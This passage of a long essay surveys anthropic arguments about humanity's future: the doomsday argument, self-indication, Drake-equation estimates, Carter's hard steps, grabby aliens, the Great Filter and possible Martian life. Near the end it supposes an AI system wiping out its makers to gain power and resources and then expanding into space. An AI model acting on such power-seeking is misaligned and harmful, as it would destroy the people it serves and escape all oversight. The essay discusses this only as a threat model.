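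### How self-indication cancels it

Most philosophers who reject the doomsday argument look for a mistake in it, and the leading candidate is that it ignores the fact that you exist. The larger total has 1,000 times as many people, so under the self-indication assumption, which also removes the anthropic shadow, your existence favours it by 1,000 to 1. If you start with odds of 1 to 99 for the smaller total, they become 1 to 99,000. Your place in the order of births then favours the smaller total by 1,000 to 1, which returns the odds to 1 to 99, or a probability of 1%.

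Olum defends the rule with another coin toss. Heads creates ten people in numbered rooms, tails creates a thousand, and you find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Leslie and Bostrom would say that heads is now 99% likely, while Olum says 50%. He argues that if the experimenter picks everyone at random from a large pool of volunteers, the fact that she picked you is evidence for tails, and your low room number cancels that evidence. If she instead guarantees you a place however the coin falls, a low room number is evidence for heads. The doomsday argument works only if your existence was guaranteed like that, and Olum sees no reason to think it was. At most ten of the thousand people could have had such a guarantee, yet everyone in the rooms can reason in the same way.

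Without the rule, he adds, you could seem to control whether a star explodes. Suppose astronomers think there is a 90% chance that a nearby star will explode. Humanity resolves to settle space if the star explodes, and would then have 1,000 times as many descendants as otherwise. An explosion would now mean that you live exceptionally early in human history, so the doomsday argument lowers its probability to about 0.9%. Few people would accept this result, which holds even if the star has already exploded and the light is still on its way.

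The self-indication assumption has its own problem, which Bostrom illustrated with a thought experiment about a presumptuous philosopher. Physicists have two theories left, one in which the universe holds a trillion trillion observers and another in which it holds a trillion times as many. A cheap experiment could decide between them, but the philosopher tells them not to bother because the assumption already makes the second theory a trillion times more likely. Almost everyone thinks this goes too far. MacAskill accepts the assumption anyway and says his own argument holds regardless, because you can still ask how likely you are to be among the most influential people, however many people there are.

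Even without self-indication, the doomsday argument may be weaker than it looks. Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin (2013), in *Universal Doomsday*, suppose that the universe contains many civilisations, some of which grow a million times larger than others. Finding yourself in a young civilisation is then evidence that few of them ever grow large. If you start by thinking that any fraction from none to all is equally likely, your own civilisation's chance of long survival falls from 50% to about 7%, compared with about one in a million in the original argument. With two independent threats to survive instead of one, it falls from 25% to about 1%. Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin disagree about whether to accept self-indication, which would cancel even this milder effect.

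### Doomsday Redux

In *Doomsday rings twice*, Mogensen (2019) tries to revive the doomsday argument in a form that self-indication can't cancel. His version, which he calls Doomsday Redux, is based on your importance instead of your place in the order of births.

Suppose 10 billion people live during the time of perils, and they are more important than anyone before or after because they can affect whether humanity survives. They are one in ten of all people if only 100 billion ever live, but one in 10,000 if 100 trillion do. Finding that you are one of them is therefore 1,000 times as likely if the total is 100 billion. Someone who began with a 5% probability of early extinction, and so of the smaller total, would raise it to about 98%.

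Mogensen accepts that the original doomsday argument fails. Somebody occupies your place and time whether the future is short or long. Once you know that you are here now, you already know that you come before all the people who would exist only in a long future, so learning your exact place in the order of births adds nothing. Being here now is evidence for a short future, but self-indication cancels it by favoring a long one to the same degree. Being here now does not guarantee that you are important, however, so he treats your importance as further evidence for a short future, which self-indication does not also cancel.

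This step seems to fail on Mogensen's own numbers. Evidence that is equally likely on both hypotheses doesn't favor either, even if it isn't guaranteed. If you know that someone occupies your place and time on both hypotheses, then on both you are among the first 100 billion people. Ten billion of those people are important, whether or not trillions more follow. Your chance of being important is therefore one in ten on either hypothesis, so discovering that you are important should not change the odds between them.

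| What you take into account, in order | Odds of early extinction, Mogensen | Odds if importance is equally likely either way |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary evidence about the dangers | 1 to 19 | 1 to 19 |
| Self-indication | 1 to 19,000 | 1 to 19,000 |
| Being here now | 1 to 19 | 1 to 19 |
| Being unusually important | 1,000 to 19 | 1 to 19 |

Instead of insisting that extinction is near, Mogensen leans towards concluding that we are unimportant because nothing we do can noticeably change the risk. Slow institutions and complicated systems might cancel out our efforts. If so, we could still hope for a long future, but we would have no reason to work for it.

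If the last row of the table should read 1 to 19, nobody has to make that choice. Someone who accepts self-indication stays at 5%, while someone who rejects it was already at 98% because of the original doomsday argument. Learning that they are important doesn't change that person's estimate.

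## Estimating whether humanity is alone in the universe

The main evidence for Parfit's suggestion that humans are alone in the observable universe is that no one has detected any sign of intelligent life beyond Earth. This is called the Fermi observation, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked "where is everybody?" over lunch in 1950.

In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) distinguish the lack of alien visitors from the lack of alien signals, which people often confuse. Even slow ships could cross the Milky Way in about 100 million years, and the galaxy is about 10 billion years old, so anyone who wanted to settle it has had plenty of time. Most astronomers who look for signals aren't puzzled that they have found none, because they have searched so little of the sky.

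### The Drake equation

In 1960 the astronomer Frank Drake pointed a radio telescope at two nearby stars for six hours a day. The next year, for a conference on the subject, he wrote an equation for N, the number of civilisations in the Milky Way that we might be able to detect:

N = R × fₚ × nₑ × fₗ × fᵢ × fₜ × L

Multiplying all the factors except L gives the number of new detectable civilisations per year. If one appears every 1,000 years and each lasts 10,000 years, about ten exist at any time. The last column of the table gives the ranges that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord used in a 2018 model.

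| Factor | Meaning | Range in the 2018 model |
|---|---|---|
| R | New stars per year in the galaxy | 1 to 100 |
| fₚ | Share of stars with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
| nₑ | Planets per such star that could support life | 0.1 to 1 |
| fₗ | Share of those planets on which life starts | Practically 0 to 1 |
| fᵢ | Share of living planets that produce intelligence | 0.001 to 1 |
| fₜ | Share of intelligent species that give off detectable signs | 0.01 to 1 |
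| L | Years for which they do so | 100 to 10 billion |

Astronomers can estimate the first three factors from observation. For the other four, Earth is the only example. Bertolami (2025), in *On Bayesian inference considerations and other issues concerning Drake's equation of Astrosociobiology*, cites published values of N from 20 to 50,000,000. In his own calculation, he assumes that each step has at least a one in ten chance of occurring, given the one before, which rules out the possibility that life is extraordinarily rare.

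### Why best guesses mislead

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord illustrated the problem with a toy case. Suppose a star's chance of having a civilisation is the product of nine factors, and your best guess for each is 0.1. That gives each star a one in a billion chance, so you would expect 100 civilisations in a galaxy of 100 billion stars, and the chance of there being none would be about 4 in 10⁴⁴.

Now suppose each factor could be anywhere from 0 to 0.2, with every value equally likely. The average of each factor is still 0.1, and the average number of civilisations is still 100. But there is now a 21% chance that the galaxy is empty, so an empty galaxy would be mildly surprising at most. The average is high because a few combinations of large values give very many civilisations, up to 51,200. In half of all combinations, the expected number is below nine.

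The same thing happens in their full model. If you take the middle of each factor's range, counting in powers of ten, the Drake equation gives about 2,000 civilisations. If you draw each factor at random from its range many times, N is below one in 52% of the draws, which in the model means humanity is alone in the galaxy. The chance of being alone in the observable universe is 38%.

These figures don't take into account any observations of the sky. Learning that the galaxy is otherwise empty should also change what you believe about other galaxies, because it suggests that life is rare everywhere. If you were certain that we were alone in the galaxy, the chance that we are alone in the observable universe would rise from 38% to 38/52, or 73%. The effect of the actual evidence depends on what you think our failure to detect other civilisations rules out. If you count only the failure to find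 signals from the stars that astronomers have checked, the chances of being alone rise only slightly, to 53% for the galaxy and 39% for the universe. If you also assume that civilisations tend to spread and that we would have noticed them, the chances rise as high as 99.6% and 85%.

### How much depends on the origin of life

Most of this uncertainty comes from fₗ. The 2018 model represents uncertainty about the rate at which life starts as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of 50 powers of ten. This gives almost half of the probability to rates so low that the galaxy would have no life besides ours. If the standard deviation were five powers of ten and nothing else changed, the chance that we are alone would fall from 52% to about 31% for the galaxy, and from 38% to less than 1% for the observable universe.

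Critics object that nobody has justified so wide a spread, and that other reasonable choices bring the paradox back. Chemists don't know how life began, so they can't rule out a rate 50 powers of ten below the middle value, but that isn't a reason to give such rates so much weight. Some critics also complain that multiplying many uncertain fractions is biased towards an empty galaxy. This complaint is much weaker, because if you really are that uncertain about each factor, the empty galaxies are a correct consequence.

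*Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) faults the 2018 model for treating life on Earth as uninformative about life elsewhere. After a correction, it puts the chance of being alone at 32% for the galaxy and 2.4% for the observable universe. It gives the older model's figures as 48% and 26%, but Sandberg and his colleagues published 52% and 38%. A standard deviation of 50 powers of *e*, or about 22 powers of ten, gives roughly 48% and 26%, so some of the apparent disagreement may come from a difference in units.

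Our existence probably can't support such a large correction. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, calculate that the existence of an observer rules out only rates so low that the universe would probably have had no observers. With a million habitable planets, that means a chance per planet well below one in a million. But the universe may extend far beyond the part we can see. If it does, somebody would exist somewhere even if life were too rare to appear twice in the observable part, so our existence is hardly evidence against life being that rare.

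### How much of the sky anyone has searched

Radio searches mostly look for signals confined to a very narrow band of frequencies, since no known natural source produces such signals. *All-Sky Ultra-Narrowband Spectral Imaging with the OVRO-LWA* (2026) reports a search of the whole visible sky at low frequencies. Thirty seconds of data produced more than three million images and three strong candidates, but closer analysis showed that none of the candidates came from a transmitter in space.

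A signal from a rotating planet drifts in frequency. *Breakthrough Listen's Automated Commensal Technosignature Survey with MeerKAT* (2026) describes a search for signals that drift by up to 10 hertz per second, and cites an estimate that a search would have to reach 44 hertz per second to cover 99% of possible signals. Searching a wider range takes more computing, which leaves less for searching other stars.

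*A Wideband Technosignature Search of 210,191 Nearby Main-sequence Stars* (2026) looks for signals spread over many frequencies. These are harder to recognise, because active stars emit radio waves naturally and a distant galaxy can happen to line up with a nearby star. The sample is very large for the field, but it covers only about one in 500,000 of the galaxy's stars. If 10,000 civilisations were transmitting from random stars in the Milky Way, even a perfect search of that many stars would have only a 2% chance of finding one.

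Large structures are easier to look for. The review *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) cites work that uses TESS, a planet-hunting space telescope, to look for unnaturally shaped objects passing in front of stars. A civilisation that used most of its galaxy's energy should be noticeable from other galaxies. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) accepts that such civilisations are rare or absent, but argues that machines could spread through space less conspicuously.

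The silence is therefore good evidence against civilisations that transform whole galaxies, but weak evidence against ones like ours. Anyone who uses the 99.6% figure has to assume that civilisations usually become conspicuous.

### Carter's hard steps

A separate argument uses the Earth's history instead of observations of the sky. Intelligent life took about four billion years to appear here, and in roughly another billion the brightening Sun will make the planet uninhabitable for complex life. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter asked why the evolution of intelligent life and the ageing of the Sun have such similar timescales when different processes drive them.

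If evolution usually produced intelligence much faster than it did on Earth, we should have appeared when the Earth was young. If it usually took about as long as a star lasts, the match between the two times would be a coincidence. Carter preferred to think that it usually takes far longer than a star lasts. Most planets then run out of time, and the few that produce intelligence must do so before their star dies.

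He explained the delay by hard steps, evolutionary transitions so unlikely that each would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. Suppose there are two hard steps, each taking 100 billion years on average, and a planet stays habitable for five billion. The chance of completing both in time is about (5/100)²/2, or one in 800. With n hard steps, the chance grows with the nth power of the time available, so doubling that time would multiply the chance by four with two steps and by 64 with six.

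On the lucky planets, the hard steps are spread out fairly evenly. With two hard steps, each step and the time left over would take up about a third of the five billion years on average, even if one step were a hundred times harder than the other. We can therefore estimate the number of hard steps, n, from the time left over. If the Earth is habitable for 5.4 billion years in total and has 1.1 billion left, then 5.4/(n + 1) = 1.1, and n is about four.

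Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, turned this into a statistical estimate. They started by assuming almost nothing about how long each transition takes on average, giving equal weight to each power of ten from the time a bacterium needs to divide up to ten billion billion years. They then revised these starting estimates using dates from the fossil record. The table shows a version with three transitions: the first life, complex cells (those with a nucleus, as in animals and plants) and intelligence.

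| Chance that a planet like Earth produces intelligence in time | Belief before using the dates | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1% | 27% | 0.2% |
| Over one in a trillion | 51% | 6% |
| Over one in a trillion trillion | 84% | 30% |

The remaining 70% of the probability is on chances so low that we would probably be the only intelligent life in the observable universe. The dates rule out very fast transitions, since a step that usually takes a million years would not have taken a billion. But they can't rule out slow ones, because anyone who looks back on a step will find that it happened in time, however improbable it was.

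For the same reason, we can't use the dates to tell slow from extremely slow, so the 70% depends heavily on the upper limit of ten billion billion years. You would have to lower that limit to about six billion years to give even half the weight to planets with a better than 10% chance of producing intelligence. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider such limits unreasonably low, and they are probably right. Still, the estimate shares a weakness with the 2018 model, whose answer also depends on how small a probability you are willing to consider.

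The self-indication assumption reverses the result, because it strongly favours planets that reliably produce observers. Someone who used the assumption to reject the doomsday argument can't drop it here, and so should expect many observers elsewhere in the universe.

### How early life began

Kipping (2025), in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, argues that at least the first step, the origin of life, was easy. A recent study dates the last common ancestor of all living things to 4.2 billion years ago, only about 0.2 billion years after the oceans formed. If the origin of life and the later rise of intelligence were both hard steps, the chance of life starting so early in a habitable period of 5.3 billion years would be about 2 × 0.2/5.3, or one in 13. If life starts quickly wherever it can, an early start is certain. The date therefore favours a quick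 origin of life over a hard one by about 13 to 1.

By a rough calculation, applying those odds to the model would lower the 2018 estimate of the chance that humanity is alone in the galaxy from 52% to about 16%, and in the observable universe from 38% to about 5%.

There are several reasons not to go that far. Kipping himself warns that the date may turn out to be wrong and that conditions like Earth's may be rare. The odds also depend on how many hard steps came later. With three instead of one, an early start would have been more necessary, and the same reasoning gives odds of only about 7 to 1. Brewer and colleagues conclude that life's early start doesn't rule out the pessimistic possibilities, because even an extremely slow rate of life emerging would make that early start only a limited number of times less likely.

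Above all, the 2018 model assumes that at least one living planet in 1,000 produces intelligence. If complex cells are very unlikely to evolve, that minimum is far too high. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found that intelligence is probably rare even if simple life is common.

### Waiting for the environment

In a 2025 paper in *Science Advances*, Mills and colleagues doubt that there were any hard steps. They examine the five most popular candidates: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals and humans. These are usually considered improbable because each seems to have happened only once, but Mills and colleagues offer three other explanations for that.

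An evolutionary step that seems to have happened only once may have happened other times in lineages that died out without leaving a trace. Over a billion years ago, a complex cell absorbed a bacterium that could photosynthesise, and its descendants include all 500,000 species of land plants. An amoeba called *Paulinella* did much the same thing about 100 million years ago, though biologists long treated the first event as unique. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years earlier, we would not know they had existed.

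The first success may also have stopped later ones by using up the food and space. Or it may have destroyed the conditions that made it possible, as photosynthesis did when it filled the air with oxygen, which would have prevented life from starting again.

Mills and colleagues argue that humans appeared late in the Earth's history because the environment became suitable for them late. People need at least 53% of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently, and an open fire needs about 88%. The air reached those levels reliably only about 400 million years ago, so humans could not have lived here for the first 91% of the Earth's history.

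This is a good answer to the claim that one-off events must be improbable, but it doesn't show that they were likely. It also makes the answer depend partly on how likely oxygen was to rise. If the air could easily have stayed poor in oxygen until the Sun grew too hot, the rise of oxygen was itself a hard step, though a geological one. Mills and colleagues accept this, and say they have offered an alternative to Carter's model, not disproved it. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tested a version in which the last two transitions had to wait for oxygen. This made fast transitions more plausible, but the model still put over 60% of the probability on chances below one in a trillion.

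Telescopes that can analyse the air of distant planets could help decide. Mills and colleagues describe what each possibility predicts for planets like Earth:

- If the origin of life is a hard step, very few will have gases that suggest life.
- If life is easy but oxygen is hard, many will have air like the early Earth's and few or none will have much oxygen.
- If nothing is hard, all the stages of the Earth's history will be common, with more oxygen on older planets, and signs of technology will be common on planets that are old enough.

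A second, independent origin of life, on Earth or elsewhere, would also show that the first step is not astronomically unlikely. We would still learn little from any of this about the step from animals to intelligence, unless the telescopes found technology.

### Codes that need a reader

Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026) disagree with Mills and colleagues. In *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, they try to explain why two evolutionary steps, the genetic code and symbolic language, would be hard. These are close to the two steps that Carter first suggested.

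The genetic code matches sequences in DNA to the parts of proteins. A cell needs molecular machinery to read the code, but the instructions for building that machinery are written in the same code. The code, the machinery and a way of keeping the two matched therefore had to develop together. Prokopenko and colleagues think language posed a similar problem, since a symbol is useless until others can interpret it. Using game theory, they argue that only a narrow set of evolutionary paths leads through such a bottleneck, and that small disturbances push most populations off those paths.

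They call this a conjecture and give no rate for either step. A delicate process can still happen quickly if it can occur in billions of populations at once. The dates also fit the conjecture badly. The last common ancestor already had the genetic code, so if Kipping's date is right, the first step took at most about 0.2 billion years. If both steps were hard, the first should have taken about 1.8 billion years on average.

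### Civilisations that expand

If hard steps are real, it is also odd that we are here only 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang. About 95% of stars last longer than the Sun, some 2,000 times as long. With six hard steps, a planet that stayed habitable ten times as long as the Earth would be a million times as likely to produce intelligence. Most civilisations should therefore appear around small, long-lived stars in the very distant future.

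Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) suggest in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* that there is a deadline for civilisations like ours to appear. Some civilisations, which they call "grabby", expand quickly, last indefinitely and visibly change the space they occupy. Once grabby civilisations have filled the universe, nobody like us can arise in empty space, so anyone who sees an empty sky must be early.

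Their model has three parameters, and they estimate each from something we can observe:

- The power *n* sets how steeply the chance of a new civilisation rises with time. They base it on the number of hard steps in the Earth's history, and use 6 as a middle value and 3 to 12 as a plausible range.
- The birth rate comes from today's date. They assume that now is a typical time for a grabby civilisation to begin, even if ours never becomes one.
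- The speed of expansion comes from the empty sky. Slow expanders would be visible long before they arrived.

Ignoring the expansion of the universe, light from a civilisation that starts a billion light years away reaches us after a billion years. If the civilisation expands at 30% of the speed of light, it arrives 2.3 billion years after we could first see it. At 90%, it arrives only 0.1 billion years after we could first see it, which leaves little time for anybody to see it coming. Hanson and colleagues conclude that grabby civilisations expand at more than half the speed of light.

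With these values, grabby civilisations already control 40% to 50% of the universe, but their light has not reached us. They appear about once per million galaxies, and our descendants would meet one in roughly 200 million to two billion years. Quieter civilisations could be more common, but they would have to outnumber grabby ones by more than 10,000 to one for us to expect that even one other had ever existed in our galaxy. For us to expect one to be active there now, the ratio would have to be over ten million to one, even if each lasted a million years.

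Hanson and colleagues agree with the more pessimistic versions of the 2018 model about the galaxy, but not about the universe, where they think Parfit was wrong. Since nobody has seen a grabby civilisation, their disagreement with him rests on the puzzle of why we appeared so early. Much of that puzzle disappears if planets around small stars can't support complex life. Hanson and colleagues reply that this limit would have to be very strict, and that life might take many paths, for example on worlds covered by ocean. But Snyder-Beattie and colleagues predict from their model that red dwarfs, the smallest and most common stars, are at least 10,000 times less hospitable than the Sun. Brewer and colleagues also think life around red dwarfs may be uncommon, since we find ourselves around a different kind of star. Climate models and observations of planets around red dwarfs could test this.

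The estimate of speed is less secure still, because it assumes that we would recognise occupied space. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* argues that a quiet expansion would leave a much weaker trace, so an empty-looking sky would be weak evidence that no one is expanding. Hanson and colleagues also allow that the changes to occupied space may be subtle. They predict that if so, and if the expansion is slower, astronomers who look carefully enough will find its borders as long circular arcs across the sky.

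## What a silent sky says about our survival and our importance

Humanity may be alone because life rarely develops as far as it has on Earth. Or civilisations may be common but nearly always fail before they spread, in which case ours will probably fail too.

### Hanson's nine steps

Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, lists nine steps from dead matter to a civilisation that fills the space around it:

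1. A suitable star system
2. Something that reproduces, such as RNA
3. Simple single cells
4. Complex single cells
5. Sexual reproduction
6. Life with many cells
7. Tool-using animals with big brains
8. The stage humanity has reached
9. Expansion through space

As far as anyone can tell, nothing around the billion trillion stars we can see has completed all nine steps, so at least one of them must be extremely unlikely. Hanson calls this obstacle the Great Filter.

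If each star had a 3 in a billion trillion chance of producing an expanding civilisation, we would expect three such civilisations, and the chance of finding none would be only 5%. Since we see none, the true chance is probably lower. Hanson thinks humanity has better than a one in 1,000 chance of starting to expand within a million years. If he is right, the chance that a star reaches step eight, humanity's current stage, is below about 3 in a billion billion. If instead one star in a million gets that far, the chance of completing the ninth step is below 3 in a million billion. Humanity's prospects therefore look worse if the past steps were easy.

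All this assumes that we would notice an expanding civilisation. Hanson argues that some members of any competitive society would eventually settle new places and visibly change them. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) cites a survey of 100,000 galaxies that found none where a civilisation uses more than 85% of the starlight. The survey covered roughly a hundred-thousandth of the stars in Hanson's count, and it could have missed a civilisation that used less energy.

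A filter ahead of us doesn't have to be extinction. Travel between stars may be too difficult, or civilisations may lose interest in it. People could then live on Earth for another billion years without completing the ninth step. The argument also doesn't imply a date, so even a deadly filter might be thousands of years away.

### What could stop almost everyone

A danger can be serious and still be too small to explain the silent sky. If a million civilisations had reached our stage and 99% of them had destroyed themselves, 10,000 would be left to spread. If each had instead faced the one in six risk that Ord gives humanity this century, and been safe afterwards, about 830,000 would be left.

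Bostrom (2008), in *Where Are They?*, rules out asteroids and supervolcanoes as the filter because some civilisations would be lucky enough to escape them. He also rules out collapses that people recover from, because a civilisation that collapsed a thousand times before it succeeded could still have reached us hundreds of millions of years ago. He thinks the most likely deadly filter is a technology that virtually every advanced civilisation discovers and that almost always destroys its inventors. This would be an extreme version of the black ball in his later urn comparison.

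A lower risk, such as a steady 20% per century, could do the same within about 10,000 years, but only if nearly all civilisations went that long without becoming safer or settling other stars.

Hanson suggests that if the filter may lie ahead, people should take extra care with physics experiments that could destroy the world and build refuges that could survive a disaster. This is sensible advice against ordinary dangers, but it is less reassuring against a filter that stops almost every civilisation, because the others presumably thought of taking precautions too.

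### Why life on Mars would be bad news

Bostrom hopes that Mars has always been lifeless. If life began independently on two planets around the same star, it has probably begun millions of times across the galaxy. In that case the origin of life could not be the filter, and a filter ahead of us would be more likely.

Take one early step, the origin of life, and one late step, from a civilisation like ours to one that spreads. Suppose one of them has a one in a trillion trillion chance of happening and the other has a one in two chance. The sky would be silent whichever step is the hard one. If you are 90% sure that it is the early step, you should give humanity a 45% chance of spreading, which is 90% of one half.

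If scientists found that life began independently on Mars, we should become almost certain that the late step is the hard one, because life had a one in two chance of starting there if the early step is easy and practically no chance if it is hard. Our estimate of humanity's chance of spreading would then fall from 45% to practically zero.

The example exaggerates how bad the news would be, because it leaves out the steps in between. Suppose you give a 60% chance that the hard step is the origin of life, 30% that it is the origin of complex cells, and 10% that it lies ahead. The other numbers stay the same.

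| Where the hard step is | Before looking at Mars | If Mars had its own microbes | If Mars was always lifeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | 60% | Practically 0 | 75% |
| Complex cells | 30% | 75% | 19% |
| Ahead of us | 10% | 25% | 6% |
| Humanity's chance of spreading | 45% | 38% | 47% |

Finding microbes would more than double the chance that the hard step lies ahead, but would lower humanity's chance of spreading by only about seven percentage points. Finding fossils of complex animals would be much worse news, because it would rule out the possibilities in the first two rows. Bostrom makes the same distinction, saying we might still hope for a filter in our past if Mars had only simple life.

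### The rock called Cheyava Falls

In September 2025 NASA announced that its Perseverance rover had found one of the strongest potential signs of past life on Mars, in a spotted rock called Cheyava Falls, but NASA did not say it had detected life. According to Space Daily's *In September 2025, NASA announced that a Perseverance sample* (2026), the rock lies in a dried-up river valley and holds organic carbon and traces of chemical reactions that could have given microbes energy.

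The case has become somewhat stronger since. Gohd (2026), in *Did NASA just find evidence of ancient life on Mars?*, reports hundreds of detections of organic material in two mudstones, the most robust so far in the crater the rover is exploring. But Inyama (2026), in *A Mars rover found organic carbon just sitting on a rock*, explains that ordinary chemistry could also have made these carbon-containing molecules, and that only samples brought to Earth can settle the matter. *Proto-Biosignatures and Planetary Geochemical Metabolism* likewise warns that scientists must examine non-living explanations before inferring biology from the minerals.

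NASA does not yet have a way to bring those samples to Earth. Smith (2026), in *NASA Looking for New Ways to Return Perseverance Samples From Mars*, reports that NASA ended its earlier plan last year, after the estimated cost rose to $11 billion. A new team will start work in January and aims to recommend an approach by the end of 2027.

China may be the first to bring back Martian rock. Its Tianwen-3 mission should launch in 2028 and return in 2031. The mission's top scientific goal is to find signs of life, its chief scientist told Xinhua (*Chief scientist of China's Tianwen-3 mission says search for signs of life*, 2026). The mission will collect its own samples, so it may find life elsewhere on Mars without explaining Cheyava Falls.

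For now, the rock should hardly change anyone's view of the filter. If rocks like it are three times as likely on a planet that once had life as on one that never did, humanity's chance of spreading falls from 45% to 43% in the example with three possible hard steps.

Bostrom's argument requires that life on Mars began independently, so even proof of past life there would not be enough. Impacts have thrown pieces of Mars into space, and some have landed on Earth. Microbes might have made the same journey, in which case life may have begun only once. A very different biochemistry would point to a separate origin, but a rock billions of years old may not preserve enough detail to show it.

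### Why the silence is weak evidence of doom

Sandberg and his colleagues argue that the silence gives us little reason to expect extinction. In their model, detecting no one lowers the median estimate of how often life begins on suitable planets by a factor of 7 to 10³⁷, depending on what you think we would have noticed. The median estimate of how long civilisations last falls by a factor of two at most.

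The difference arises because they are much more uncertain about the origin of life than about later steps. Suppose the chance of an early step, such as the origin of life, could be anywhere from 1 to 1 in 10⁴⁰, with equal weight on each power of ten, and the chance of a late step anywhere from 1 to 1 in 100. You then learn that their product is less than 1 in 10²⁰. The median for the early step falls by a factor of about three billion, while the median for the late step falls by only about 5%, because only the early step could be improbable enough to explain the silence by itself.

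A simpler calculation leads to much the same conclusion. Suppose you start with a 1% belief in a late filter, meaning that almost every civilisation fails before it spreads. A late filter would guarantee a silent sky. Without one, the sky could still be silent because we are alone in the observable universe, which has a 38% chance in the 2018 model. The silence therefore multiplies the odds of a late filter by 1/0.38, or about 2.6, which raises your 1% to about 2.6%.

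This reassurance depends on how likely we were to be alone. With the corrected 2026 estimate of 2.4%, the same 1% would become about 30%. Sandberg and colleagues say that their conclusion can change if scientists narrow the uncertainty about past steps to less than about seven powers of ten. Finding that life began independently on Mars would narrow it a lot, though scientists would still need to know how often simple life leads to intelligence.

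Another exception they name is radical uncertainty about the share of intelligent species that become detectable. Their model never puts this share below 1 in 100, so it rules out in advance a filter that stops all but one species in a billion. Their lifespan estimate is also less informative than it looks. When they account for the absence of settlers, their formula uses the rate at which civilisations appear and lifespan cancels out, so that version could not have changed their estimate of how long civilisations last, whatever astronomers had seen.

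Their argument is still a good answer to anyone who treats the silence as strong evidence of doom, but it is less useful against someone who has other reasons to think that civilisations almost always destroy themselves.

### Self-indication and the filter

Katja Grace argued in her 2010 thesis, *Anthropic Reasoning in the Great Filter*, that the filter is probably ahead of us. She used the self-indication assumption, which favours easy early steps because they would put many more civilisations at our stage. If the early steps are easy, a hard late step has to explain the silence.

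In the example with one early and one late step, about half a trillion trillion times as many civilisations reach our stage if the late step is hard. Even if you first gave a hard late step a one in a billion trillion chance, under self-indication you would then favour it by about 500 to 1.

This is awkward for people who use self-indication to answer the doomsday argument, because the same rule predicts that civilisations like ours hardly ever spread.

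In a 2008 essay, Bostrom rejects the step that Grace's argument depends on. He writes that every observer will find that intelligence arose on their own planet, whether it is common or rare. Our existence therefore isn't evidence that intelligence arises easily, as long as the universe is large enough for it to arise somewhere. On this view, the prediction of doom is another case of the presumptuous philosopher.

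You can also accept the rule but doubt that it predicts extinction. It favours theories on which many civilisations reach our stage, whatever happens to them later. They might survive for millions of years without leaving home, or spread in ways we can't see. If advanced civilisations run simulations of people like us, the rule may even more strongly favour the idea that we are in one. The silence would then be part of the simulation, and no evidence of how often real civilisations fail.

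These replies weaken the case for extinction more than the case that civilisations rarely spread. Someone who accepts the self-indication assumption and rejects the simulation hypothesis should still doubt that humanity will fill the galaxy, and put less weight on estimates of future population that assume it will.

### AI as the filter

In 2024 the astronomer Michael Garrett proposed that AI might be the filter. A civilisation may develop superintelligent AI before it can live securely on more than one planet, and then destroy itself. He suggested that technological civilisations typically last less than 200 years, which would put our end within the next two centuries.

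AI fits part of Bostrom's description, since most advanced civilisations would probably invent it. But an AI system that wiped out its makers to gain power and resources would have reason to expand into space, where it would find far more of both, and the sky would then not look empty. Hanson makes a similar point about probes that alien civilisations might send to destroy other life. He sees no good reason for such probes not to colonise the systems they visited too, since that would give them more probes and deny resources to their rivals.

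The power-seeking, forward-planning AI that Carlsmith fears is therefore a poor explanation of the silence. AI is a more plausible filter if it helps people kill one another before machines can run industry without them, or if it destroys its makers and then breaks down. Either might happen often, but to explain the silence it would have to happen in almost every civilization that builds AI.

The silence gives us no reason to worry less about AI either. Civilisations that control their AI could spread, and so could machines that have replaced their makers. If we see neither, we learn that few of either kind exist nearby, but almost nothing about which outcome is more common, so the evidence about AI risk has to come from AI systems themselves.

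Two replies from 2026 concern what AI would do if it survived. Sergey Popov argues that civilisations will hand more of their decisions to AI, and that a rational AI might see no point in galactic expansion if the main motives for it are prestige and romance. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* accepts that AI might give up building empires, but asks why it would refuse to make backups.

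By the paper's calculation, a 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light would need 12.5 gigawatt-hours of energy, about what a large power station produces in half a day. Launching one probe a year would reach all of the roughly 10,000 stars within 100 light years in about 20,000 years. A civilisation that wanted to preserve its knowledge would have a strong reason to use so little energy to do so. Popov's explanation also requires nearly every civilisation to make the same choice, because a few exceptions could spread across the galaxy.

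The paper therefore puts the filter before the point at which AI can run and extend industry in space by itself. Its guess is that humanity is 50 to 200 years from that point. If the filter is still ahead of us, it would then fall within the next two centuries, but the paper also allows that life or intelligence may be rare. The paper expects the probes to be small and hard to detect, which weakens its inference from nobody having found one, and hardly anyone has searched the Moon or the asteroids for them.

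### Whether being alone raises the stakes

Parfit wrote in 2017 that if we are the only rational beings in the universe, "it matters even more whether we shall have descendants or successors". He hoped that some of them might create worlds good enough to give everyone, including those who had suffered most, a reason to be glad that the universe exists. If nobody else can create such worlds, the loss of humanity would permanently end that possibility.

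In *The Hinge of History*, Singer (2021) recalls writing twelve years earlier that astronomy shows our place in the universe to be "not particularly significant". A blog post by Holden Karnofsky, then a co-head of the funder Open Philanthropy, made him reconsider. It argued that people alive now may help decide whether billions of stars are ever populated. Singer wondered whether this was the latest version of an old delusion that humans are the centre of everything, since in so large a universe someone else would surely fill the galaxy if we didn't.

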